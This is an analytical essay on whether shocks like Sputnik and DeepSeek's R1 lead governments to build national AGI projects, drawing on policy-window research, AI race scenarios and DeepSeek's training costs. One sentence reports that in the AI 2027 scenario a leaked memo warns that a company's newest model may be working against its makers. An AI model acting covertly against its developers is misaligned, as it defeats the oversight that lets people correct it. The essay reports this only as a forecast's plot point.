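# Sputnik and the DeepSeek "Sputnik moment": do technological shocks start national AI projects?

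## The two events and the question they raise

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. Within a year the United States had founded two agencies, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), and had begun to spend more on science. In January 2025 a Chinese start-up called DeepSeek released an artificial intelligence (AI) model, R1, and American investors and politicians called it AI's "Sputnik moment".

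Sputnik and DeepSeek were both shock events, meaning sudden, public events that make a government or its public think a rival has gained in an important technology. People call a shock event a "Sputnik moment" to say that it demands a national effort to catch up. Whether the label fits matters for race scenarios, which are written forecasts where competition between the United States and China drives AI development, often to disaster. Many of them assume that a shock event will push a government into building artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself. AGI is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Sputnik, as a precedent, makes this assumption look reasonable, and DeepSeek offers a chance to see whether it holds for AI.

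### Sputnik, 1957–58

The satellite was less of a bolt from the blue than its legend suggests. Both countries had promised to launch one for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific program that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. The United States had announced its entry, Project Vanguard, in 1955, and by the autumn of 1957 Vanguard was late and over budget. Four days before the launch a Soviet scientist told a conference in Washington that his country was "on the eve of the first artificial earth satellite", a remark that worried Vanguard's director, as Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, recounts. The main dates come from Launius and from NASA's history of its own origins:

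- 4 October 1957: the Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1, a 183-pound aluminum sphere with a radio beacon that beeps.
- 3 November 1957: Sputnik 2 follows, with a dog, Laika, on board.
- 6 December 1957: the White House has invited the press to watch a Vanguard test launch. The rocket rises about three feet and disintegrates in flames.
- 31 January 1958: an Army team under Wernher von Braun, the German-born rocket engineer, launches Explorer 1, the first American satellite.
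- 7 February 1958: the Defense Department sets up ARPA.
- 29 July 1958: President Eisenhower signs the law that founds NASA, which opens on 1 October.

### DeepSeek, 2024–25

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public. Customers can use a closed model only by sending requests to its owner's servers. Export controls here are the US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. DeepSeek trained its models on the H800, a chip that the American company Nvidia built with reduced specifications so that it could be sold in China under those rules.

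- 26 December 2024: DeepSeek (2024) announces V3, a large open-weight language model, and names "inclusive AGI" as part of the company's mission.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek (2025) releases R1, which it made by putting V3's base model through large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company puts R1 level with o1, then a leading model from the American firm OpenAI, in mathematics, coding and reasoning. It publishes the weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and sell what they build from them.
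- 26 January 2025: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posts that R1 "is AI's Sputnik moment", as Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported the next morning.
- 27 January 2025: technology shares fall around the world. Nvidia loses $593 billion of market value, at that time the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, and the Nasdaq index drops 3.1 percent, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025), in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*.

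In another post, which Carew and colleagues also quote, Andreessen called R1 "a profound gift to the world" because anyone could use it, so he was not obviously asking for a government program. Politicians used "Sputnik moment" in its more familiar sense. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was telling his colleagues that this was AI's "Sputnik moment" and that the country risked losing its lead. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, add that every major Chinese release since, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, has set off the same talk of who is winning.

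### Five levels of response

Governments can respond to a technological shock in many ways, most of which fall far short of building the technology themselves. We can sort these responses by how much the government takes on. The examples here come from cases other than Sputnik and DeepSeek.

1. Statements and hearings. School shootings in the United States fill the news and the congressional agenda but do not often change policy, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, point out.
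2. Restrictions on the rival. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on a list of firms that American suppliers could not serve without a license.
3. New or reorganized agencies. Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration to take over the screening of air passengers.
4. More public money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $52 billion to make and study semiconductors in the United States.
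5. A government-directed project with a fixed technical goal. In the Manhattan Project of the Second World War the US Army ran the work, the government paid for it, and the goal was a working atomic bomb.

State mobilization is a government's use of money, agencies, law and orders to speed up a technology. A government can therefore react strongly to a shock without mobilizing, since blocking a rival's purchases does not in itself speed up work at home. The levels of mobilization also need not come in order, since a legislature can approve money without founding an agency, or found an agency and underfund it.

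A national AGI project is a level 5 response in AI, meaning that a government directs the building of AGI and pays for most of it. In the week before the markets fell, President Trump announced Stargate, a venture to put $500 billion into data centers and other AI infrastructure. His announcement did not make it a state project, since the money was to come from private backers, including OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Carew and colleagues called it a private-sector plan, which is more accurate than Hetzner's description of it as the Trump administration's program.

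### From shock to project

For a shock to end at level 5, several things must happen in roughly this order. An event must occur, and officials or the public must read it as evidence that a rival has pulled ahead or is about to, whether or not this is true. Launius, for example, writes that Sputnik created "an illusion of a technological gap". That reading must cause enough alarm to push other business aside. Somebody must have proposals ready that officials can adopt while the alarm lasts. The government must then found or reshape agencies and fund them. Last, it must set a technical goal and take charge of reaching it.

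The sequence can stop at any step. Alarm can fade before anyone drafts a bill, and a new agency can spend decades on a broad research program with no single goal. If each of the five steps after the event had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would run to the end about one time in six (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). The 70 percent is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figures and they surely differ from step to step. But a scenario that jumps straight from the event to the project assumes that every step is close to certain, and that assumption needs a justification.

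### Kingdon's policy windows

Political scientists have studied the middle of this sequence for forty years, mostly without rockets or AI in mind. The idea they use most comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of how the US federal government chooses which problems to address. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarizes his scheme. Kingdon described three streams that flow through government at the same time and largely independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think officials should fix. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists draft and refine. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of office, lobbying and the public mood. Big changes become possible when the three meet during a policy window, a short period in which an event makes it possible to pass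 proposals that could not pass before. Kingdon called the people who bring the streams together "policy entrepreneurs".

Kingdon found that a solution usually has to exist before the policy window opens. After that, he wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch", a line central to Cairney's (2018) account in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*. This is because attention shifts quickly from one issue to the next, while a workable proposal for major change takes years to develop. The extracts from Kingdon's book in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* describe specialists trying out ideas over lunch, circulating papers, introducing bills, taking criticism and floating the ideas again, in a process that "may be endless". Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes another passage, in which Kingdon writes that advocates "lie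 in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

Von Braun's team launched Explorer 1 less than four months after Sputnik 1, using a plan that the government had earlier declined to approve. Four months would have been far too short to develop a satellite program from scratch. Similarly, Congress built NASA on an aeronautics committee that had existed for four decades. Whether a shock could start a national AGI project therefore depends partly on how much alarm it causes, but at least as much on whether somebody already has a plan, with an agency to run it and a budget, that enough officials could accept.

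Kingdon's scheme explains how an issue reaches the agenda better than it explains what happens next, and many issues that reach the agenda go no further. Signé recounts that later scholars therefore split the window in two. In the agenda window, a problem and a proposal come together. In the decision window, the proposal's fate depends on the balance of power between parties and on anyone with a veto. Cairney makes a harsher criticism, that most researchers borrow the metaphor of streams and windows without tying it to evidence. Famous cases carry this risk because anyone who knows that NASA exists can look back and find a window. The safeguard is to check facts that could have turned out otherwise, above all whether a written proposal was circulating before the event and who was pushing it.

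### Birkland's focusing events

Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for the push that gets a problem noticed. It could be a crisis or a disaster, but he also included "a powerful symbol that catches on", which fits Sputnik. Thomas Birkland then made the idea precise enough to study. In *After Disaster*, he compared the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition, as quoted by DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues, covers events that are sudden and relatively rare, that do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, that concentrate the harm on a definable place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn about at virtually the same time. He called these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get or what it will lead to.

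Sputnik 1 fits the definition rather well. The scientists in charge of the American satellite learned of it when the press did, at a reception in the Soviet embassy in Washington, from a *New York Times* reporter whose office had telephoned him. The harm lay in what a country with such rockets might do with them in the future. DeepSeek fits the definition less well. Engineers had been able to use V3 for a month, and R1 for a week, before the share prices moved. (Carew and colleagues give 10 January as the launch date of V3, but DeepSeek's own announcement is dated December.) Nvidia's shareholders were the first people to suffer measurable harm.

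Birkland's main finding is that many events that look as if they should open a policy window do not. According to Signé's summary, much depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organized groups are ready to use the event. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings draw at least as much attention but seldom have such a result. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the conflict, since each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem to crowd out the other. They add that even a new law may change little, because many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing institutions.

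They also report research suggesting that a single event tends not to open a window, and that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates. If that applies here, Sputnik's effect may have come from a series of events, since Americans saw two Soviet satellites and a televised American failure within nine weeks in 1957. The research concerns floods and similar disasters, however, and may not carry over to a rival's engineering success, which injures nobody. Still, it gives a reason to watch for a series of Chinese releases and to be careful about concluding too much from R1 alone.

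### Why the order of events matters

A measure that a government decided on before a shock cannot be a result of it, but popular accounts of both episodes blur this. They include Project Vanguard in the Sputnik story, though Washington had announced it two years before the launch. They also connect chip export controls with DeepSeek, but the main rules date from October 2022, and DeepSeek trained on a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. Stargate is less clear-cut because Trump announced it on 21 January 2025, one day after R1 came out but nearly a week before the alarm. Still, it is hard to believe that anyone put together a $500 billion venture in a day in response to a model that most of Washington had not heard of.

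Kingdon's argument implies that a shock will often lead governments to adopt old proposals. The plan for Explorer 1 predated Sputnik, but the decision to fly it came afterward, so Sputnik can explain only the decision. For any measure, both the date of the proposal and the date of the decision need checking, because a shock can prompt the adoption of an earlier proposal but cannot have caused an earlier decision.

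The fact that a policy followed a shock is much weaker evidence that the shock caused it. Budgets may already have been rising, and governments may have had other reasons to act. The DeepSeek case is especially hard to judge because Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. A change of president is one of the clearest examples of movement in Kingdon's politics stream, and it can open a policy window on its own. To credit DeepSeek with an American measure of 2025, one would want some evidence that the new administration would not have taken it anyway, such as a draft that changed after 27 January or funding that departed from earlier plans.

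## What AI race scenarios assume about a trigger

Four texts from 2024 and 2025 give the most detailed accounts of how a government might come to build AGI itself. They differ on what would push it to do so.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had recently fired, published the earliest of these scenarios in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and insists that this is a forecast and not a wish. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made such a project the first of its 32 recommendations. It asked Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

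Two more texts followed in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a leading American company, "OpenBrain", and its Chinese rival, "DeepCent". It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and presents a best guess, not advice. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists for their firm, Gladstone AI, to learn how the United States could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, without China stealing or sabotaging it.

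The events that move governments in these texts are of three kinds:

- **A rival's public success.** Another country shows openly that it has caught up or gone ahead.
- **Theft or sabotage.** A government discovers that a rival has stolen or damaged its own country's AI.
- **A leap at home.** A domestic company builds a model so powerful or so frightening that officials no longer want to leave it to the company.

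| Text | What moves the government | When | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A leap at home, probably along with the discovery of Chinese infiltration | Alarm around 2026 or 2027, project running between late 2026 and 2028 | Level 5 |
| The Commission | Rivalry with China in general, no single event | At once, in November 2024 | Level 5 |
| *AI 2027*, China | America's growing lead | Mid-2026 | Level 5 |
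| *AI 2027*, United States | A stolen model, then a leap at home, then a leaked warning about a model at home | February, August and October 2027 | Mostly levels 2 and 3, with plans for more |
| Harris and Harris | Theft and sabotage; for full public funding, AI that plainly resembles a weapon of mass destruction | No date, but "abruptly" | Government direction, much of the money private |

### A rival's public success

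The clearest case is the Chinese government in *AI 2027*. By mid-2026 in the story, export controls have left China with about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. Hawks in the Communist Party warn that the country can no longer ignore the race. The General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, begins to nationalize AI research. Companies must share what they learn, the best researchers gradually join a group under DeepCent, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to a secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

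In this account, China reacts to a gap that has been widening for years, not to a single shock like Sputnik. This agrees with the finding from disaster research that windows for policy change tend to open as experience accumulates. China is also well behind when it acts. Americans in 1957 believed that they were behind too, whereas R1 in January 2025 only matched a model that OpenAI had already released. If states act because they fear they have lost the lead, R1 was a fairly weak trigger.

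The Commission shared the concern about China but did not wait for an event, and published its proposal ten weeks before the DeepSeek market fall. On 4 February 2025, eight days after the fall, Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) carried an interview with two of the commissioners about the report's prospects. So one of Kingdon's conditions held, at least roughly, because a written proposal for a national AGI project was already in circulation when the alarm came and had people ready to promote it. The proposal was thin, though, since it stressed partnerships between government and companies but offered no specific investment plan. Critics also immediately objected that the Commission had little evidence for the race it wanted to win.

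### Theft and sabotage

Harris and Harris write that until the American laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose", so they do not see falling behind China as the main danger. US intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies are free to try, so a discovery in San Francisco could reach Beijing before it reaches Washington. In the scenario they describe, an American company gets visibly close to superintelligence, and China might then copy what it needs, quietly sabotage the company's further work, and give the stolen technology to its own firms to finish. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former officers of the National Security Agency, thought this was the most likely outcome if nothing changed.

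DeepSeek plays a small part in their argument. They cite R1 as proof that Chinese engineers are first-rate and take reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports as a sign of state interest, but they present neither as the trigger for the American project.

Aschenbrenner also thinks the discovery of Chinese infiltration is "fairly likely to be a major factor in the ultimate trigger", because every member of Congress would then have an opinion about AI security. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies copy the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in February 2027. About 25 servers each leak some 4 percent of the file, and the operation takes under two hours. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorizing cyberattacks on DeepCent, but it does not take over the company. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*,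 a January 2026 scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, also includes a theft of Agent-2.

Harris and Harris list several smaller thefts that became public, including one by a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and another by hackers who took a cryptographic key from Microsoft. None led the US government to take charge of an AI laboratory. This is weak evidence, because losing a complete frontier model would be far more serious, but it suggests that discovering a theft is not enough to start a national project. Officials may also keep a theft secret, in which case it can alarm the White House without creating public pressure on Congress to fund a project.

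### A leap at home

Aschenbrenner thinks the main force is progress inside American companies. He expects models to improve in large yearly jumps until somebody sees a terrifying demonstration, perhaps an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or one that breaks into critical systems unaided. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI hacking will frighten people before AI bioterrorism does.

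In *AI 2027*, too, officials are first impressed by an AI's hacking ability. In February 2027, before the theft, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government. The model is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. AI then rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staffer gives the President a memo of options, up to full nationalization. His technology industry advisers warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security terms in a defense contract.

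By August the models are doing most of OpenBrain's research, and the mood in Washington is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War. The White House tightens export controls. It also draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to take other companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise the company's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. (The law's reach is uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, thinks a literal reading might allow the government to monopolize the computing power that frontier AI needs, but notes that others dispute whether this is feasible, especially without Congress or the courts.)

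In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The story then splits into two endings. By that point, the American government has a large say in OpenBrain but doesn't own it or pay for most of its work, so the arrangement falls short of a national AGI project.

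The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI. That total was almost 20 percent of the federal government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris think Congress could find money on that scale, but probably only after "warning shots" that made AI look unmistakably like a weapon of mass destruction. If the government waited for such a leap, it would be too late to run a national project securely, because safe data centers and trustworthy components take years to build. They wrote their report so that a plan would exist beforehand, as Kingdon's work implies it should. Under their plan, the Department of Energy would supervise a partnership with the companies. Public money would pay for security, control of the AI and oversight, while private investors would keep funding capabilities in return for a share of the profits.

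The DeepSeek case can test only the claim that a rival's public success leads a government to act. R1 was a foreign model that its maker gave away, and no American company had just produced something that scared the US government. Some American firms accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, but that is very different from spies copying a secret model. If R1 failed to produce a national project, this counts against the hope that a Chinese success would get the Commission's proposal through Congress, but much less against Aschenbrenner's forecast or Harris and Harris's. Testing whether a leap at home leads a government to act requires separate evidence. For example, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that a new frontier model made officials who had sneered at AI safety reconsider.

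### Aschenbrenner's argument, step by step

Of the four texts, *Situational Awareness* gives the fullest argument that a project will happen. The argument is roughly as follows, with the premises that rest on history marked.

1. AI keeps improving in large jumps, and by 2027 or 2028 it can do the work of software engineers and other office workers.
2. Scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close. **(History: most physicists doubted the atomic bomb until experiments changed their minds.)**
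3. A frightening demonstration, or the discovery of Chinese spies, convinces Washington that AI will decide wars.
4. The government, which has been slow and clumsy, suddenly acts on a huge scale. **(History: Covid in March 2020, and the Second World War.)**
5. Officials conclude that start-ups cannot protect superintelligence from China, control it safely or be trusted to command it. **(Partly history: American society keeps nuclear weapons under government command.)**
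6. The government therefore takes the lead, the main companies merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and Congress provides trillions of dollars. **(History: the Manhattan Project, and Boeing's work on bombers for the military.)**

Step 4 matters most, and its precedents support it less than they seem to. Sputnik is not among them. During Covid, Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks, more than 10 percent of GDP, but most of it went to supporting households and businesses. This shows that Congress can spend quickly, but not that it will direct a technical project. The vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, would have been a closer match, and there the government paid and coordinated while private companies developed the vaccines.

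The atomic bomb project is a true level 5 case, but no public event started it. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, and the resulting committee took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 (about $135,000 today). In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full effort began in December 1941, the month the United States entered the war. Aschenbrenner tells this story to show that governments act late. The government in this case was also at war and acting on a secret scientific judgment, and neither condition held when DeepSeek released R1.

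Both precedents also ended in a massive response, which is presumably why they came to mind. A fair test would include warnings that governments heard but did little about.

The strength of open models is another problem for step 5. Aschenbrenner expected them to fall behind as companies kept their best methods secret, so that a country that secured its laboratories would keep its lead. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, marks this prediction wrong because the best open Chinese models were three to six months behind the proprietary frontier. Securing the laboratories would then delay China but not deny it the technology, which would weaken the case for a government project. One reader replied that even this gap leaves the leaders far enough ahead to keep an arms race urgent. That depends on how much a few months matter, and Aschenbrenner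 thinks they could decide a war.

### Control without a project

The main opposing forecast is that Washington will practice "soft nationalization". On this view the government will gain control of AI companies bit by bit, through many smaller measures, and will take full ownership only as a last resort. Those who make this forecast accept much of Aschenbrenner's picture. They agree that advanced AI will affect national security and that the United States will insist on staying ahead. They doubt that a single project is the likely result, for three reasons:

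- Officials believe that competition between private companies is why America leads, and would hesitate to end it.
- Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories are tightly bound up with the rest of their businesses. Buying or seizing them would bring enormous legal and political resistance.
- Cheaper measures can probably meet the same security needs. The government could require security clearances, put officials on company boards, approve large training runs in advance, or hold a "golden share" that lets it veto major decisions.

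One of their illustrations closely matches the case of a rival's public success. In 2029, news leaks that China has built swarms of AI-controlled drones that can fight without human direction, and the American public is alarmed. The US government responds with a bigger military partnership with the AI companies, clearances for researchers, seats on company boards and permits for advanced chips, but it does not start a Manhattan Project. Full government ownership appears only in a scenario set in 2035, where the government buys one small biotechnology company whose AI can design extremely lethal viruses.

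Events in 2026 fit this forecast reasonably well. President Trump signed an order for voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early access to them, and officials reportedly discussed taking stakes in AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. But the forecast is easy to satisfy, and it can hardly fail if every new rule counts. One early reader objected that government contracts and some kinds of oversight hardly count as nationalization, since most American industries are subject to a good deal of regulation.

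The two sides are also closer than their labels suggest. Aschenbrenner says that his project need not involve literal nationalization, and that the companies might relate to the Defense Department as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. The forecasts still differ on whether the companies will merge their work toward one goal with public money. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including some in government, thought the government would run such a project badly day to day.

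### When a government misreads the race

A trigger can also be false, because a government could misjudge a rival's AI much as Americans misjudged Sputnik. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a centralized project is likely or desirable, warns that worry about keeping up with adversaries could unintentionally change how much risk the project's leaders accept. Leaders who overestimated their rival would take extra risks with a dangerous technology to win a race that was less close than they thought, or that did not exist. She proposes a separate team whose only job is to estimate the danger, a division that tracks what adversaries are actually doing, and a standing option to stop.

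Whether a government's estimate of its rival affects its decision to race depends on the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing then earns more points whatever the rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), so news about the rival should make no difference, and a government with these preferences would race without a shock like Sputnik.

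A shock changes the decision only for a government that would prefer to hold back as long as its rival does. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 4 and racing alone at 3, because hurried AI is dangerous even for the winner. The other values stay at 2 if both race and 0 if only the rival does. Let *p* be the chance it gives to the rival racing. Racing is then worth 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*, and restraint is worth 4(1 − *p*), so racing is better once *p* exceeds one third. A shock that raised the government's estimate from 20 to 50 percent would make it race, even if the rival had changed nothing. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

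Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a race to AGI was under way when they wrote, and they add that a country's choices affect whether its opponent races. A country that starts a national project because it wrongly believes it is in a race could therefore cause its opponent to start racing.

### The forecasts in December 2026

As of December 2026, the United States has no national AGI project. Congress has not created the program that the Commission recommended in its report two years ago. Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that work on a secure, gigawatt-scale data center might have to begin within months for a project to matter, and twenty months have passed since then.

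Aschenbrenner's forecast of a national AI project could still come true. He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027 and gave a range of late 2026 to 2028 for the project, so only the earliest part of the forecast period has arrived. The two-year scorecard marked the prediction "Open" in mid-2026. It rated his forecasts of computing power, investment and models' skill at knowledge work as on track, which suggests that the technology has followed his forecast more closely than the government has.

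In *AI 2027*, the first state project begins in China by the middle of 2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are still releasing competing models under their own names, so the scenario's merger of Chinese laboratories has not visibly happened. The American events are not due until 2027, and AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has since lengthened its timelines. It explained in November 2025 that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI, while its median estimates were somewhat later. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the theft of February 2027 would move to early 2028 and the Oversight Committee of October 2027 to early 2029. This conversion is rough, because the 65 percent describes 2025 and the pace can change. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*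 (2026) has already moved the expected dates slightly earlier.

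## How large the gap was and how the alarm spread

In 1957 the Soviet Union had a lead in heavy rockets, but a smaller lead in missiles than many Americans feared. In January 2025 DeepSeek had no lead over the best American models, but it was closer to them than most investors had assumed and had reached that level cheaply.

### What Sputnik implied about missiles

Sputnik 1 weighed about 184 pounds, while the satellite that Project Vanguard was preparing weighed three and a half. Five days after the launch, Eisenhower admitted to reporters that the weight had "astonished" scientists. Sputnik 1 carried little except a radio transmitter, but the rocket that launched it was the R-7, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that Soviet engineers had built to carry a nuclear warhead. Sputnik 2 weighed 1,121 pounds. Lifting it took at least 500,000 pounds of thrust, enough to send a missile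 5,000 miles, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a study of his presidency.

The main worry was therefore about missiles rather than satellites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged it by telling the *New York Times* that the United States had no ICBM, because if it had one, it would easily have launched its own satellite. According to NASA's history, Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, announced that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon".

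This was only half right. The R-7 could cover the distance, but Sputnik's weight was partly a sign of backwardness. Soviet engineers could not yet shrink their instruments or make light alloys, so they needed an enormous rocket to lift simple equipment. Their warheads did not yet fit in the missile's nose cone, and its guidance was too poor to hit a target reliably. Eisenhower's advisers had not worked this out in October 1957 either.

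The United States could also have gone first. On 20 September 1956 an Army Jupiter-C missile climbed 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite, but von Braun had instructions not to put one in the nose cone. When Eisenhower asked about this after Sputnik, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles told him there was "no doubt" that the Army's rocket could have orbited a satellite at least a year earlier. The administration had picked Vanguard, a new rocket, because it wanted to share the scientific results openly and avoid delaying its missiles. The United States came second largely because the administration had never treated launching a satellite as a race.

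### Secret photographs and "freedom of space"

Eisenhower had better information than his critics. Since 1956 American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union at 70,000 feet, photographing strips 125 miles wide and 3,000 miles long. The pictures showed that Soviet ICBMs were still in early testing and that the Soviets were not preparing to deploy them. On this evidence the Soviet Union was at most a few months ahead, and America's deterrent bombers were in no danger of a surprise attack. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, advised Eisenhower to tell the public that the United States could take such pictures. Eisenhower refused because exposure would have put the flights at risk, so he had to ask the country to trust him without seeing the evidence.

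Sputnik even helped Eisenhower. A plane that flies over another country without permission violates its airspace, and Eisenhower admitted that he would consider Soviet flights over the United States an act of war. Nobody had settled whether the same rule applied to satellites, but no government protested when Sputnik crossed its territory. On 8 October Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing the freedom of international space. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite, which the Air Force was already developing to replace the U-2.

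Eisenhower's public calm was therefore sincere. He told a press conference that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but he also said he wished the United States were further ahead with missiles, and the newspapers were not reassured.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's best-known number, $5.6 million, is an estimate of the cost of V3's final training run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplied the total hours that the company's Nvidia H800 chips spent on that run by $2, the assumed price of renting one chip for an hour.

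| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, accounts for nearly all of it. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and each trillion took 180,000 chip-hours, for a total of 2,664,000. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would take about 54 days to do this.

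The reported 2,664,000 chip-hours are believable. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as 6 × active parameters × tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To finish in the reported time, each chip would have averaged around 340 trillion operations a second, about a third of the H800's rated speed at ordinary 16-bit precision, which is normal for a well-run training job.

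The trouble lies in what people took the figure to mean. It leaves out:

- earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data, which DeepSeek said it had excluded;
- the full price of buying the chips (at an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million);
- salaries and the collection of data;
- the training of an R1-type model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to improve V3;
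- the cost of running V3 for its users.

It also leaves out R1, the model that caused the alarm. DeepSeek published no cost for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* printed *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the supplement put R1's training at $294,000, on top of the cost of the base model. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported that R1 used 512 H800 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, or about twelve days on 512 chips. Counting only the final runs, V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million.

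So $5.6 million is a fair price for one training run and a very poor estimate of what it would take to build a second DeepSeek. Many comparisons in January 2025 blurred the two. Huw Roberts was more careful in RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. He set the figure against an estimated $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4o, and added that DeepSeek's overall costs were significantly higher. (Stanford's 2024 AI Index gave $78 million for GPT-4, an older model.)

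### How far behind DeepSeek was

The clearest estimate of the gap came from Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a research organization that works on innovation policy. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), he told a House subcommittee on 8 April that DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from mid-2024, about eight months behind. He based this estimate on a comparison between V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. The two had similar benchmark scores, and Anthropic had reportedly finished training its model around eight months before DeepSeek finished V3.

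Fist also argued that V3's low cost was less surprising than it looked. An outside estimate put the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.65 × 10^25 operations, roughly ten times what V3 needed. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about fourfold each year across the industry, so a model trained eight months later should be cheaper. Fist concluded that V3 "wasn't too far off" the trend.

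V3 looks rather better than that on his own numbers. At fourfold a year, the cost should fall by a factor of about 2.5 in eight months, but V3 was ten times cheaper, a saving that would normally take about 20 months. The comparison relies on one outside estimate of one American model, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that DeepSeek was ahead of the trend in efficiency even though it was behind in capability.

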